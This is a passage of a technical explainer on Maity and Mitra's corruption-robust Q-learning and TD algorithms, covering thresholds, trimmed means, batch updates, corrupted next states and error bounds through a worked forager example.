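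As in the 2024 algorithm, the burn-in is too short for the trimmed mean's cut-offs to end up in the right order. With these settings, the right order requires about 7,600 rewards, but the burn-in guarantees about 845. In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra acknowledge that the cut-off formula implicitly requires the inflated corruption fraction to be at most 1/8, which a short list violates. If the learner again uses 0 until a list is long enough, the coin-tossing forager needs about 35,500 steps on average before it can estimate the reward for its rarest pairs. The forager that stays nine times in ten never collects enough rewards to do so, since its rarest pair has only about 4,300 at the end of the run.

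### Rejecting an estimate instead of clipping it

When a reward estimate exceeds the threshold Gₜ in magnitude, Maity and Mitra's 2024 algorithm clips it to Gₜ or −Gₜ, whereas Robust Async-Q replaces it with 0. Both rules keep r̂ within the threshold, which is all the bound on the Q-table requires, but they lead to different errors when the estimator fails.

Suppose the true mean for staying at the rich site is 2, but the estimate is 1,000 and the threshold is 15.5. Clipping returns 15.5, an error of 13.5, while rejection returns 0, an error of only 2. In general, rejecting an estimate gives an error of at most R̄, because the true mean is always within R̄ of 0, whereas clipping can give an error of up to Gₜ + R̄. Neither rule changes a false estimate of 15, because it is below the threshold.

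Rejection is riskier than clipping when the threshold is too low. With a threshold of 1.9, a perfect estimate of 2 would become 1.9 under clipping and 0 under rejection. This is one reason the threshold must leave room for the estimator's ordinary error. The learner could avoid the problem by clipping to the interval from −R̄ to R̄, as suggested in the previous section for the 2024 algorithm. The error after a failure would then be at most 2R̄.

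The two algorithms also treat early data differently. The 2024 algorithm uses a threshold of 2r̄ in the first rounds, so early estimates enter the table within limits. Robust Async-Q keeps them out until the burn-in ends. This reduces the proof's bound on early errors from 3r̄ to R̄ per step, but the learner makes no progress during the burn-in.

### How the proof handles random counts

Let λ(s, a) be the long-run share of steps spent on the pair (s, a), and let Nₜ(s, a) be the number of visits up to step t. Its average is λ(s, a)t. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, gives

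P( Nₜ(s, a) ≤ ¾ λ(s, a) t ) ≤ 2 exp( −3λ(s, a)t/104 ).

The burn-in is just long enough to make the right-hand side at most δ₁/(4SAT) for the rarest pair. A union bound over all pairs and steps then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁/4, every pair has at least ¾λ_min t rewards at every step t after the burn-in.

The proof then splits the event that an estimate is bad according to the number j of rewards in its list. For each fixed j of at least ¾λ_min t, the trimmed-mean guarantee bounds the error by Cσ̄(√(log(8/δ₁)/j) + √ε), with a failure probability of at most δ₁. Replacing j by its lower limit gives the expression in the threshold. Averaging over j keeps the failure probability at most δ₁. Including the chance that some list is too short, Maity and Mitra bound the total failure probability by 2δ₁ per step, which is δ/2 over the whole run.

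So with probability at least 1 − δ/2, every estimate after the burn-in is accurate and the threshold rejects none of them.

### The bound and its factors of 1/λ_min

With step size α = log T/(λ_min(1−γ)T), and T larger than both T̄ and log T/(λ_min(1−γ)), the final table satisfies the following with probability at least 1−δ:

‖Q_T − Q*‖ ≤ ‖Q₀ − Q*‖/T + O( [σ̃/(λ_min^(3/2) (1−γ)^(5/2))] × [log T/√T] × √log(SAT/δ) + σ̃√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)) ).

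Compared with the synchronous bound, the new feature is the division by powers of λ_min. (The corruption term in the theorem contains σ̃, but the proof gives the smaller σ̄, so large mean rewards that hardly vary do not add to the bias.)

To see where the powers come from, look at a single entry whose pair has share λ of all steps. It receives an update of size α about once every 1/λ steps, so on average it behaves as if it had a step size of αλ at every step. Its distance from the optimal value unrolls into

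(1−αλ)ᵗ⁺¹ × starting error

\+ Σₖ αλ(1−αλ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ × [ (TQₖ)(s, a) − (TQ*)(s, a) ]

\+ Σₖ α(1−αλ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ × error at step k,

where T in front of a table is again the Bellman optimality operator. The error at step k includes the reward error and the next-state error if the step visits this pair. It also includes an error from the random choice of pair, since the entry gets a whole update or none instead of a share λ of one at every step. The reward error depends only on the pair's list of rewards and the threshold, not on the table. The next-state error and the visit error do depend on the table, but under independent sampling they average to zero given the past, and together they never exceed 12Cσ̃/(1−γ) in size.

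The weights in the middle line add up to at most 1. Those in the last line lack the factor λ, so they add up to as much as 1/λ. The proof bounds each part of the error separately, and the powers of 1/λ_min arise as follows:

| Part of the error | Accumulation over steps | Step size | Short reward lists | Total power of 1/λ_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state and visit noise | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
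| Statistical error of the reward estimates | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Corruption bias | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The noise is proportional to √(α/λ_min), and α contains a factor of 1/λ_min because the rarest pair needs a large step size for its entry to move far enough in T steps. The statistical error of the rewards is proportional to α√(T/λ_min), where the square root reflects the rarest pair's short list of rewards. This error therefore scales with 1/λ_min^(3/2). The theorem combines that factor with the factor 1/(1−γ)^(5/2) from the noise. No single part of the error has both, since the reward part has only 1/(1−γ)², so the stated bound is somewhat larger than the sum the proof produces.

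Because the bound on the statistical error contains 1/λ_min to the power 3/2, the number of steps needed to bring that error down to a given level grows as 1/λ_min³. Moving from the fair coin to staying nine times in ten divides λ_min by 5, so the bound requires 125 times as many steps. An earlier bound for ordinary asynchronous Q-learning, which Maity and Mitra cite in their batching paper, contains 1/λ_min to the first power and would require 25 times as many. The claim that Robust Async-Q matches existing guarantees thus holds for the dependence on T and 1−γ but not on λ_min. The rarest pair gets one-fifth as many visits after the change, so 5 times as many steps might be enough.

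#### Does corruption really hurt rare pairs more?

The factor 1/λ_min on the corruption bias is more worrying, because more data does not reduce it. It is 4.7 for the coin-tossing forager and 23 for the one that mostly stays. With SA state-action pairs, λ_min is at most 1/(SA), so the factor is at least SA. Even if the constant in the bound is 1, the bias term for a table with 1,000 entries is below σ̃/(1−γ) only if ε is below one in a million.

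Maity and Mitra explain the factor of 1/λ_min by saying that poisoned data for the least-visited pair makes its mean reward harder to estimate. That is true when an adversary picks which steps to corrupt, but it doesn't account for the factor under Huber contamination. There, a rarely visited pair has the same average share of false rewards as any other, and once its list of rewards is long enough, its estimate has the same bias of order σ̄√ε.

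The factor comes from how the proof adds up the errors. It charges each entry a reward error of Cσ̄√ε at every step, and the weights α(1−αλ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ then multiply this by up to 1/λ. But a reward error reaches an entry only at steps that visit its pair, which are a share λ of all steps. Counting only those steps gives

Cσ̄√ε × λ × 1/λ = Cσ̄√ε,

and the factor cancels. The number of visits is random, so this calculation is about an average, but the fluctuations are small. For "rich, move", with T = 100,000 and the forager that mostly stays, α is 0.013 and the weights on actual visits add up to about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. A sharper version of the same proof should therefore remove the factor without any change to the algorithm, at least when the steps are independent. Maity and Mitra remove it in a different way, by updating in batches, which is the subject of the next section,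 and their lower bound on the achievable error does not contain it either.

### When the scale of the rewards is unknown

Robust Async-Q needs R̄ and σ̄, but only for its threshold, as the trimmed mean uses neither. In some applications nobody knows how large genuine rewards can be. Maity and Mitra therefore propose a reward-agnostic variant, Robust Async-RAQ, which replaces both bounds with a power of time, tᵖ, where p is a positive integer. After the burn-in the threshold is

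G̃ₜ = C tᵖ ( √(4 log(8/δ₁)/(3λ_min t)) + √ε ) + tᵖ.

Because the unknown σ̃ is a constant, tᵖ eventually overtakes it, and from then on the new threshold is higher than the one a learner that knew σ̃ would have used. If σ̃ is 1,000, this takes 1,000 steps with p = 1 and only 4 with p = 5. The burn-in usually lasts longer than either, and when it does, not knowing σ̃ never causes the variant to reject a good estimate.

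However, the threshold now gives the table little protection. At step 100,000 it exceeds 100,000 with p = 1 and 10²⁵ with p = 5, so a very large false value can reach the table if the estimator fails. The only guaranteed bound on the table is now 3CTᵖ/(1−γ) instead of 3Cσ̃/(1−γ).

This breaks the proof where it uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to bound the noise. The inequality uses the largest possible size of each random step, which is now of order Tᵖ, and cancellation between steps reduces the total only by a factor of order √T. The resulting bound is of order T^(p−1/2), so for every permitted p it grows as the learner collects more data. A threshold that grows more slowly, as t^(1/4), would give an error bound that shrinks as T^(−1/4), but the threshold would take 10¹² steps to reach a σ̃ of 1,000.

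#### The Shamir–Spencer inequality

The large bound is far too pessimistic because the table almost never gets that large. With probability at least 1 − 2δ₁T, all estimates are accurate and the table stays within the old bound of 3Cσ̃/(1−γ). The proof needs an inequality that can use both the large bound and the smaller, high-probability one. Maity and Mitra found one in a 1987 paper by Shamir and Spencer about how many colours a random graph needs, and they know of no earlier use of it in reinforcement learning.

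Let X₀, …, Xₙ be a martingale, a sequence in which each change averages to zero given the past, and let X₀ be constant. Suppose that

- |Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ| ≤ cᵢ with probability at least 1 − r,
- |Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ| ≤ bᵢ always, and
- bᵢ√r ≤ cᵢ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ − 2n√r,

|Xₙ − X₀| ≤ √( 32 (Σ cᵢ²) log(2/δ) ) + √r Σ bᵢ.

If the changes are nearly always small, their sum is about as small as it would be if they were always small. The rare large changes add a correction equal to their maximum total size times √r and slightly raise the probability of failure.

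A gambler plays 10,000 fair rounds. Each round changes the gambler's wealth by at most 1 with probability at least 1 − 10⁻¹², and never by more than 1,000. With δ = 0.01, the first term of the bound is 1,302 and the second is 10, so the total change is at most 1,312 with probability at least 97 percent. At the same probability, Azuma–Hoeffding with steps of 1,000 gives a bound of about 290,000.

The proof builds a second martingale, Y, that copies X but leaves out its large changes. When X changes by more than cᵢ, Y stays where it is. Leaving out these changes would give Y a small drift, which is at most bᵢ√r per step, so the construction subtracts it. If the chance of a large change, given the present value of X, ever reaches √r, Y stops for good. By Markov's inequality this happens at any given step with probability at most r/√r = √r. The changes in Y never exceed 2cᵢ, so ordinary Azuma–Hoeffding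 applies to Y. And unless X makes a large change or Y stops, which together have probability at most 2n√r, the two sequences differ only by the accumulated drift of at most √r Σ bᵢ. (With changes of at most 2cᵢ, this argument gives 8 in place of the 32 in the stated bound.)

#### What the missing information costs

For Q-learning, bᵢ contains Tᵖ, cᵢ contains σ̃ instead, and r is 2δ₁T. The correction √r Σ bᵢ is negligible only if √r is small enough to offset both Tᵖ and the sum over up to T steps. The variant therefore uses a much smaller failure probability for each estimate:

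δ₁ = δ²/(512 S²A²T^(2p+3)),

which makes √r equal to δ/(16SA T^(p+1)).

Since δ₁ enters the bounds only through logarithms, the rate in T stays the same, but the burn-in grows. For the coin-tossing forager with T = 100,000, it rises from 5,256 steps to about 14,700 with p = 1 and about 29,600 with p = 5. A larger p makes tᵖ exceed σ̃ sooner but lengthens the burn-in. With p = 1, a burn-in of 14,700 steps covers any σ̃ up to 14,700, so a larger p helps only if σ̃ might be larger than that.

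The error bound is the same as for Robust Async-Q, except that σ̃ in the statistical term becomes σ̃^(1+1/(2p)) and the constant grows with √p. The extra power accounts for the steps before tᵖ exceeds σ̃, when the threshold may still reject good estimates. It also makes the bound depend on the unit of measurement. Recording rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies σ̃ by 100 and should multiply every error by 100, but the statistical term in the bound grows by a factor of 1,000 with p = 1 and 158 with p = 5. If the burn-in lasts until tᵖ exceeds σ̃, the proof does not need the extra power.

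"Reward-agnostic" refers only to the scale of the rewards. The learner must still know λ_min and an upper bound on ε.

### Correlated steps

In a real stream, the forager's next position depends on its present one. The genuine rewards on a pair's list are still independent measurements of the same mean, because the reward noise and the coin tosses that decide which rewards are false are independent of the path, and the behaviour policy ignores the rewards. The next-state error also still averages to zero given the past. But visit counts fluctuate more than Bernstein's inequality for independent steps allows, and the visit error no longer averages to zero, because the learner's present position makes it likelier to visit some pairs next than others.

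Maity and Mitra avoid the problem by discarding most of the data. The learner keeps every τ-th step and ignores the rest, with τ large enough that the kept steps are practically independent. To choose τ, let d(t) be the largest difference between the probability of any event t steps from now, given the present step, and its long-run probability. A step here means the state, the action and the next state together. The mixing time τ̄ is the first t at which d(t) is at most 1/4. After ℓ mixing times, the difference is at most 2^(−ℓ). The learner sets

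τ = ℓτ̄, where ℓ = log₂(2T/δ), rounded up.

The proof uses a coupling, which means constructing two random sequences together so that they agree as often as possible. One is the sequence of n = T/τ kept steps. The other consists of n truly independent draws from the long-run distribution. If the stream starts in its long-run distribution, it is possible to construct them so that they differ anywhere with probability at most

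n × d(τ) ≤ T × 2^(−ℓ) ≤ δ/2.

When the two datasets agree, the algorithm produces the same table from either, given the same reward noise and the same false rewards. The bound for independent data therefore also applies to the stream, but with T/τ samples instead of T, so the statistical error grows by a factor of √τ. The corruption bias does not change, because the kept rewards are as likely to be false as the others. According to Maity and Mitra, bounds for ordinary Q-learning on uncorrupted streams contain a similar factor.

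The loss of data can be severe. These are the values for the forager with T = 1,000,000, δ = 0.01 and p = 1:

| | Tosses a fair coin | Stays nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing time τ̄ | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Keeps one step in | 56 | 168 |
| Steps kept | about 17,900 | about 5,950 |
| Growth of the statistical error, √τ | 7.5 | 13 |
| Burn-in, τT̄ | about 947,000 steps | about 14.2 million steps |

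The coin-tossing forager discards 98 percent of its data. It needs about 16,900 kept steps before its first real update, so the burn-in takes up 95 percent of the run. The forager that mostly stays would not begin to learn within the million steps.

Part of this loss comes from the general formula for τ, which assumes only that the dependence halves with each mixing time. Under the fair coin, the dependence falls to an eighth of its value with each step. With this rate in the coupling argument, keeping one step in 9 would be enough, which gives the forager six times as much data and a burn-in of about 152,000 steps. A learner could use this spacing only if the true rate is known.

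Discarding the rewards is especially wasteful, because the dependence between steps does not affect them. A learner could add every reward to its lists and skip steps only when updating the table, which would give the trimmed mean τ times as many rewards. Maity and Mitra do not analyse this version, and their coupling argument would need extending to cover it, because the table would then depend on the skipped steps through the lists.

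## Update in batches and handle corrupted next states

The proved corruption bias of Robust Async-Q is of order σ̃√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)), so it grows as the least visited state-action pair becomes rarer. Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound for any method, of order σ̄√ε/(1−γ), which does not depend on λ_min. In July 2026 they closed this gap with BR-Async-Q (Batch Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning), which collects data for thousands of steps without changing the Q-table, then updates every entry at once. It also handles corrupted next states, which the earlier robust algorithms assume never occur.

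At each step, the adversary can replace the reward with any number with probability ε_R, and the reported next state with any state in the problem with probability ε_Y. Whether each corruption can occur is independent of the past, but the two may be correlated with each other. The learner always sees its current state and action correctly. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption about recorded data, for technical simplicity. Joint corruption had been studied before 2026 (Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2021), but Maity and Mitra know of no earlier guarantee for asynchronous Q-learning.

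### One update per epoch

The learner divides its T steps into K epochs of H steps each. In epoch k it does the following.

1. Freeze the table Qₖ and start two empty lists for every pair, one for rewards and one for next-state values.
2. At each step, add the observed reward to the current pair's first list. Look up the reported next state s′ in the frozen table and add max over a′ of Qₖ(s′, a′) to the second list.
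3. At the end of the epoch, compute the trimmed mean of each reward list, in the version for Huber contamination, with failure probability δ₁ = δ/(4SAT). Clip the result to the interval from −G to G and call it R̂.
4. Clip each next-state value to the interval from −B to B and average the list. Call the result μ̂.
5. Set Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = (1−α) Qₖ(s, a) + α [ R̂(s, a) + γ μ̂(s, a) ] for every pair, and discard all the lists.

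The two limits are

G = C σ̄ ( √(2 log(8/δ₁)/(λ_min H)) + √ε_R ) + σ̃ and B = 3Cσ̃/(1−γ).

G has the same form as the threshold in Robust Async-Q, but it stays constant because every epoch has the same length. If the epochs are long enough, G is at most 3Cσ̃, so by the same induction as for the 2024 algorithm, no entry of the table ever exceeds B in absolute value.

Suppose the forager tosses a fair coin to decide whether to stay or move, with γ = 0.8 and T = 1,000,000. The settings in the theorem below give 139 epochs of 7,194 steps and a step size of just under 0.5. Each of the two rarest pairs gets about 1,540 visits per epoch.

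If a pair receives no visits during an epoch, the algorithm sets both of its estimates to 0 and the update multiplies its entry by 1−α. One such epoch would cut the entry for "poor, move" from 7.5 to about 3.8. The theorem requires epochs long enough to make this very unlikely, but a practitioner might well choose shorter ones. One of Maity and Mitra's simulations has 4,000 pairs and epochs of 1,000 steps, so at least three quarters of the entries shrink in every epoch. It seems safer to leave unvisited entries unchanged. The proof would still hold, because the table stays within B and the main argument covers only runs in which every pair gets enough visits.

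### Why the table has to stay frozen

While the table is frozen, the genuine next-state values on a pair's list vary only because the next states vary. If the forager's table equals Q*, about three quarters of the genuine values on the list for "poor, move" are 10 and the rest are 7.5. These values are independent draws with mean 9.375, the number required for the update. The learner can therefore estimate this mean with the same statistics it uses for rewards.

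Trimming values from a changing table could do harm. Early in a run, when the table's values are still far too low, the newest values are usually both the most accurate and the largest, so a trimmed mean would pull them toward the rest as if they were corrupted.

The idea of a frozen table comes from ordinary Q-learning. In *Periodic Q-Learning*, Lee and He (2020) analyse a learner with an online table that follows the usual update and a target table that changes only periodically. They present this as a simple version of the target networks used in deep reinforcement learning. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) traces target networks to DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a table. BR-Async-Q needs no online table because the learner only collects data between updates.

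### A false next state does less damage than a false reward

False rewards can be arbitrarily large, and when genuine rewards are heavy-tailed they cause a bias of order σ̄√ε_R. An adversary who falsifies the next state has much less freedom. It must name one of the S states, and the learner then looks up the value of that state in its own table, where no entry exceeds B in size. Each false report therefore changes one item on the list by at most 2B. If a share ε_Y of the reports is false, the average moves by at most

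2B ε_Y.

This bound is for clipping to a known range, so it contains ε_Y. Maity and Mitra point out that a trimmed mean with estimated cut-offs would have given √ε_Y instead.

The clipping in step 4 has no effect, because every next-state value comes from the table and already lies between −B and B. μ̂ is therefore a plain average. The learner does not need to know ε_Y, although the algorithm lists it as an input, and it can keep a running sum instead of a list. Protection against false next states comes from step 3, where limiting the reward estimates keeps the whole table bounded.

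Ordinary Q-learning has no such limit, and the two kinds of corruption can then reinforce each other. In the background section, one false reward of 1,000 raised the entry for "poor, stay" from 7 to 106.9. A forager that stays at the rich site never lands at the poor one, so the entry for "rich, stay" is safe from this error as long as the reported next states are true. A single false report that it has landed at the poor site raises the entry from 10 to

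0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.8 × 106.9) = 17.8.

With accurate rewards, false next states do little harm to the forager. Suppose the adversary can corrupt each next state with probability ε_Y = 0.01 and reports the poor site whenever it can. With plenty of data, the learner's value for the rich site settles at 9.90 instead of 10, and its value for the poor site at 7.41 instead of 7.5. The proof's bound is much looser. With C = 100 and σ̃ = 2, B is 3,000, so the bound on the shift in μ̂ is 60. Clipping the reward estimates to the interval from −R̄ to R̄ instead, as earlier sections suggested, would reduce B to R̄/(1−γ) = 10 and the bound to 0.2.

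### Where the factor 1/(1−γ)² comes from

The bias from false rewards contains one factor of 1/(1−γ), and the bias from false next states contains two. The additional one comes from B, because the values in the table can be 1/(1−γ) times as large as a single reward. An error of 2Bε_Y in μ̂ becomes an error of 2γBε_Y in the bracket of step 5. Repeated updates then multiply this by up to 1/(1−γ), as they do any persistent error, which gives

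2γBε_Y/(1−γ) = 6Cγσ̃ε_Y/(1−γ)².

This growth is real, at least while ε_Y is small. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) study how wrong a value estimate can be when it is computed from an inaccurate model. Their worst case has two states, each of which leads back to itself. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad one gives 0, so the good state's value is 1/(1−γ). If the model wrongly includes a probability p of moving from the good state to the bad one, the estimate falls to 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

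An adversary who falsifies next states can create exactly this model by reporting the bad state with probability p = ε_Y. The losses below are for ε_Y = 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | True value of the good state | Actual loss | Linear bound γε_Y/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 99 |

The linear bound is accurate while ε_Y is well below 1−γ. For larger ε_Y it overstates the loss, because it counts the full probability of entering the bad state at every step, even though the process can enter it only once. Lobel and Parr's exact formula avoids this and never exceeds the largest possible value. The theorem for BR-Async-Q uses the linear form, so its next-state term is uninformative when γ is very close to 1. Even so, in the last row, 1 percent of false reports causes a loss of half the true value.

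Whether corrupted rewards or corrupted next states matter more depends on the discount factor. If we ignore constants and set σ̄ = σ̃, the next-state term is larger when ε_Y/(1−γ) exceeds √ε_R. If both corruption fractions are 0.01, this happens when γ is above 0.9.

### The theorem

Maity and Mitra set the number of epochs and the step size to

K = 2 log T/(1−γ), rounded up, and α = log T/((1−γ)K),

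and require at least

T ≥ K × (64/λ_min) × log(8TSA/δ) steps,

with the product after K rounded up. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the final table satisfies

‖Q_K − Q*‖ ≤ ‖Q₀ − Q*‖/T + O( [σ̃/(1−γ)^(5/2)] × √( log T × log(SAT/δ) / (λ_min T) ) + the larger of σ̃ε_Y/(1−γ)² and σ̄√ε_R/(1−γ) ).

The proof is shorter than the one for step-by-step updates. Bernstein's inequality shows that, with high probability, every pair gets at least λ_min H/2 visits in every epoch. The guarantees for the two estimators then bound the error in the bracket by some Δ, for all pairs and epochs at once. Contraction gives

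‖Qₖ₊₁ − Q*‖ ≤ (1 − α(1−γ)) ‖Qₖ − Q*‖ + αΔ,

so after K epochs the starting error has shrunk by a factor of at least T, and the rest is at most Δ/(1−γ). There is no need for a martingale argument across the run, because the proof simply adds up errors that are already small.

The statistical error has two full factors of 1/(1−γ), one from the range of the next-state values and one from the accumulation of errors. The remaining half power comes from dividing the data among K epochs, where K is proportional to 1/(1−γ).

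#### Rare pairs

The two algorithms depend on the minimum visitation probability as follows.

| | Robust Async-Q | BR-Async-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | 1/λ_min^(3/2) | 1/λ_min^(1/2) |
| Corruption bias from rewards | 1/λ_min | No dependence |
| Steps for a given statistical error | 1/λ_min³ | 1/λ_min |
| Extra steps if the forager stays nine times in ten instead of tossing a coin | 125 times as many | 5 times as many |

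Maity and Mitra credit the improvement to variance reduction, since each update averages many samples. This explains the smaller statistical error but not the smaller corruption bias, which loses its factor because every entry now changes exactly once per epoch. The weights on the errors of successive epochs are α, α(1−α), α(1−α)² and so on, which add up to at most 1 for every pair, however rarely it is visited. A more careful count should remove the factor from Robust Async-Q as well, so batching makes the better bound easy to prove but is probably not necessary for it.

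With clean data, the statistical error of BR-Async-Q also improves on the 1/λ_min in Qu and Wierman's bound for ordinary Q-learning, but not on the best earlier result. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* had already analysed a variance-reduced method that also works in epochs and needs on the order of 1/(λ_min(1−γ)³d²) steps for a small enough target error d. BR-Async-Q adds robustness, but its bound implies on the order of 1/(λ_min(1−γ)⁵d²) steps, which is larger by a factor of 25 at γ = 0.8.

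### Many learners and one server

*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, October 2026) applies the same design to a group of learners that explore the same decision process and report to a central server. A fraction ε of the learners can send the server anything. The honest learners freeze the shared table during each epoch, average the rewards and next-state values they collect for each state-action pair, and send the averages. The server combines the messages with a trimmed mean and updates the table.

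Here the corruption bias goes to zero as the learners collect more data. Ignoring logarithms and powers of 1/(1−γ), it is of order ε/√(λ_min T), where T is the number of steps per learner. Longer epochs bring the honest learners' averages for a pair closer together, so a false message must be closer to them to avoid being trimmed. A single learner cannot benefit from this, because its false rewards are mixed with the genuine ones before any averaging.

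The factor of λ_min appears again in this setting because a rare pair gives each honest learner fewer samples to average. The honest messages are then more spread out, which makes a false one harder to detect. Maity and Mitra conjecture that no method can avoid this.

### What the learner gives up by discarding its rewards

BR-Async-Q discards its rewards and next-state values at the end of each epoch, although only the next-state values are out of date.

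This saves memory. In the forager's million-step run, the learner stores 7,194 rewards at a time instead of a million. Maity and Mitra suggest reducing memory use further with an estimator that processes rewards as they arrive, such as the online trimmed mean in Yao and Sundaram's *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022).

The drawback is that every epoch has to supply enough data by itself. With δ = 0.01, the theorem's minimum is about 900,000 steps for the coin-tossing forager and 5.5 million for the one that stays nine times in ten. The trimmed mean needs even more. At ε_R = 0.01, its cut-offs are in the right order only if each list has about 10,000 rewards, and the coin-tossing forager reaches that in every epoch only if the run lasts about 7.5 million steps. A list in Robust Async-Q has to reach that length only once because it keeps growing,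 whereas BR-Async-Q restarts each list from empty 159 times.

Discarding rewards also makes the estimates noisier. In a run with 139 epochs, each reward estimate uses less than 1 percent of the pair's data. Some of the noise averages out over successive epochs, so the increase in noise is smaller than this suggests. For the entry "rich, stay", reward noise is two to three times as large as with the full history.

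A fault that comes in a burst is a more serious problem. If a sensor fails for one of the 139 epochs, it falsifies 0.7 percent of the rewards in the run. Near the end of the run, this would barely change a trimmed mean of the full history, but BR-Async-Q would base an entire update on false rewards. With a step size of almost 0.5, about half of every entry would come from them. The limit G keeps the damage finite, but each later epoch is guaranteed to remove only about a tenth of the largest remaining error. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes 22 epochs, and a fault in the last epoch is never corrected.

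The learner could avoid most of these drawbacks by keeping the reward lists and discarding only the next-state values, but memory would then grow with T again, as in Robust Async-Q. The proof should cover this version too, because it adds up the absolute values of the reward errors and never uses the fact that different epochs have different rewards.

### Random corruption and independent steps

The guarantee depends on Huber contamination. Maity and Mitra say that the factor of 1/λ_min can be avoided when the adversary controls what to inject but not when to inject it. An adversary who picks the steps can still concentrate all its corruptions on a rarely visited state-action pair, and in BR-Async-Q it could also concentrate them all in the last epoch.

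The theorem also assumes that each step's state is an independent draw from the long-run distribution. Maity and Mitra expect the result to extend to a single stream if the learner keeps only widely spaced steps, as in the previous section. For the coin-tossing forager, the learner would keep one step in 68 under the general formula, which raises the minimum from 900,000 steps to about 60 million.

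In a single stream, however, the learner can easily avoid false next states. The next state at one step is the current state at the following step, and under the model's assumptions the learner sees its current state correctly. It can therefore ignore the reported next state, wait one step, and record where it actually is. The theorem's protection against false next states is useful mainly when transitions arrive as separate records, for instance from a simulator or a shuffled log. A faulty position sensor in a robot would more likely corrupt the current state as well, so the learner would file genuine rewards under the wrong state-action pair, which the theorem does not cover.

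Finally, the learner must visit every state-action pair many times in every epoch, which is practical only for small tables. Since λ_min is at most 1/(SA), a problem with a million pairs requires more than 800 billion steps at γ = 0.8 before the theorem applies.

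## Estimate the value of a fixed policy with features

Many problems have too many states to store a value for each one in a table. Temporal difference learning can instead estimate the value of a fixed policy, a task called policy evaluation, by learning one weight per feature. Robust-TD, which Maity and Mitra presented at AISTATS in 2025, learns these weights from corrupted rewards.

### One weight for two sites

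The coin-tossing forager earns 0.5 per step on average at the poor site and 1 at the rich site. With γ = 0.8, the true values are 3.33 for the poor site and 3.89 for the rich one. Suppose the learner describes each site only by its food supply φ(s), which is 0.5 at the poor site and 1 at the rich one. It then has a single weight θ and estimates the two values as 0.5θ and θ.

After each step, TD(0) uses the reward and the next site to compute a new estimate for the current site s. It subtracts the old estimate from the new one and adds α times the difference times φ(s) to the weight.

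With uncorrupted rewards and shrinking steps, the weight settles at θ* = 3.64, so the estimates are 1.82 and 3.64. The first is far too low, because one weight cannot fit both values. With each site weighted by the time spent there, the root-mean-square error is 1.16 for TD(0) and 0.91 for the best single weight, 4.58. Lee and Orabona (2026) recall in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* that the error at TD(0)'s limit is at most 1/(1−γ) times that of the best fit. A constant second feature would let the learner match both values exactly, but it would then have as many weights as sites. The guarantees below all concern the distance to θ*, so they do not cover error from poor features.

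### Rewards enter only through b

With K features, φ(s) and θ are vectors of length K, and the estimated value of s is φ(s)ᵀθ. Multiplying out the update gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ( Aₜθₜ + bₜ ), where Aₜ = φ(sₜ) ( γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ) )ᵀ and bₜ = rₜφ(sₜ).

The matrix Aₜ depends only on the states, and the reward appears only in bₜ. If the forager stays at the rich site and receives 2, then Aₜ = −0.2 and bₜ = 2. If the recorded reward is 1,000 instead, bₜ becomes 1,000 and Aₜ is still −0.2.

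Let A and b be the long-run averages of Aₜ and bₜ with uncorrupted rewards. TD(0) converges to the θ that solves Aθ + b = 0. For the forager, A = −0.157 and b = 0.571, so the weight is 3.64. False rewards change only b, but an earlier section showed that this can move the solution anywhere.

Since b doesn't depend on the current weights, we can still use old data to estimate it. The Q-learner could pool past rewards for the same reason.

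Maity and Mitra assume that every feature vector has length at most 1. This bound matters for stability even without an adversary. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with one state, one action, zero reward and a feature of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, each update multiplies the weight by −4. With a feature of 1, the factor is 0.95 and the weight converges to the correct value, 0.

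### Two plans that fail

The learner could keep a list of rewards for every state, estimate each state's mean reward and long-run share of time, and compute b from those estimates. Maity and Mitra reject this because it requires vectors as long as the number of states, which features are meant to avoid. But Robust-TD also stores a history that grows with the run, so memory is perhaps a weaker objection than lack of data. With millions of states, most lists would hold a handful of rewards or none, too few for any robust estimator to work well.

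Taking a robust average of all the rewards in one list also fails, because it estimates the mean reward per step, while b weights each reward by the features of the state where it occurred. For the forager, the mean reward is 0.714 and b is 0.571. A learner that used the mean reward in place of b would settle at a weight of 4.55, which is 25 percent too high, even with no corruption. With several features the plan makes even less sense, since b has K components and the average reward is a single number.

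Robust-TD instead multiplies first and averages afterwards. For each feature i it keeps the products

yᵢ,ₖ = φᵢ(sₖ) × (observed reward at step k).

If the stream starts in its long-run distribution, an uncorrupted product has mean exactly bᵢ. Under Huber contamination, on average at most a fraction ε of the products are corrupted. A robust mean of each list therefore gives a robust estimate of b, one component at a time.

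A drawback compared with separate lists is that the products vary with the state as well as with the reward noise. Even if every genuine reward is an exact function of the state, the list for a feature contains many different numbers, which can make a false one hard to detect. The corruption bias therefore depends on the size of the mean rewards as well as on the reward noise. Let r̄ bound the absolute values of the mean rewards, let ρ bound the standard deviations of the rewards, and let σ₁ = max(r̄, ρ, 1). The variance of an uncorrupted product is then at most 2σ₁².

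### Median of means for correlated data

The products come from a single stream, so neighbouring ones are correlated. Maity and Mitra estimate their mean with RUMEM (Robust Univariate Mean Estimator for Markovian Data). Its inputs are N products, ε, a permitted failure probability δ and the mixing time τ_mix of the states. It works as follows.

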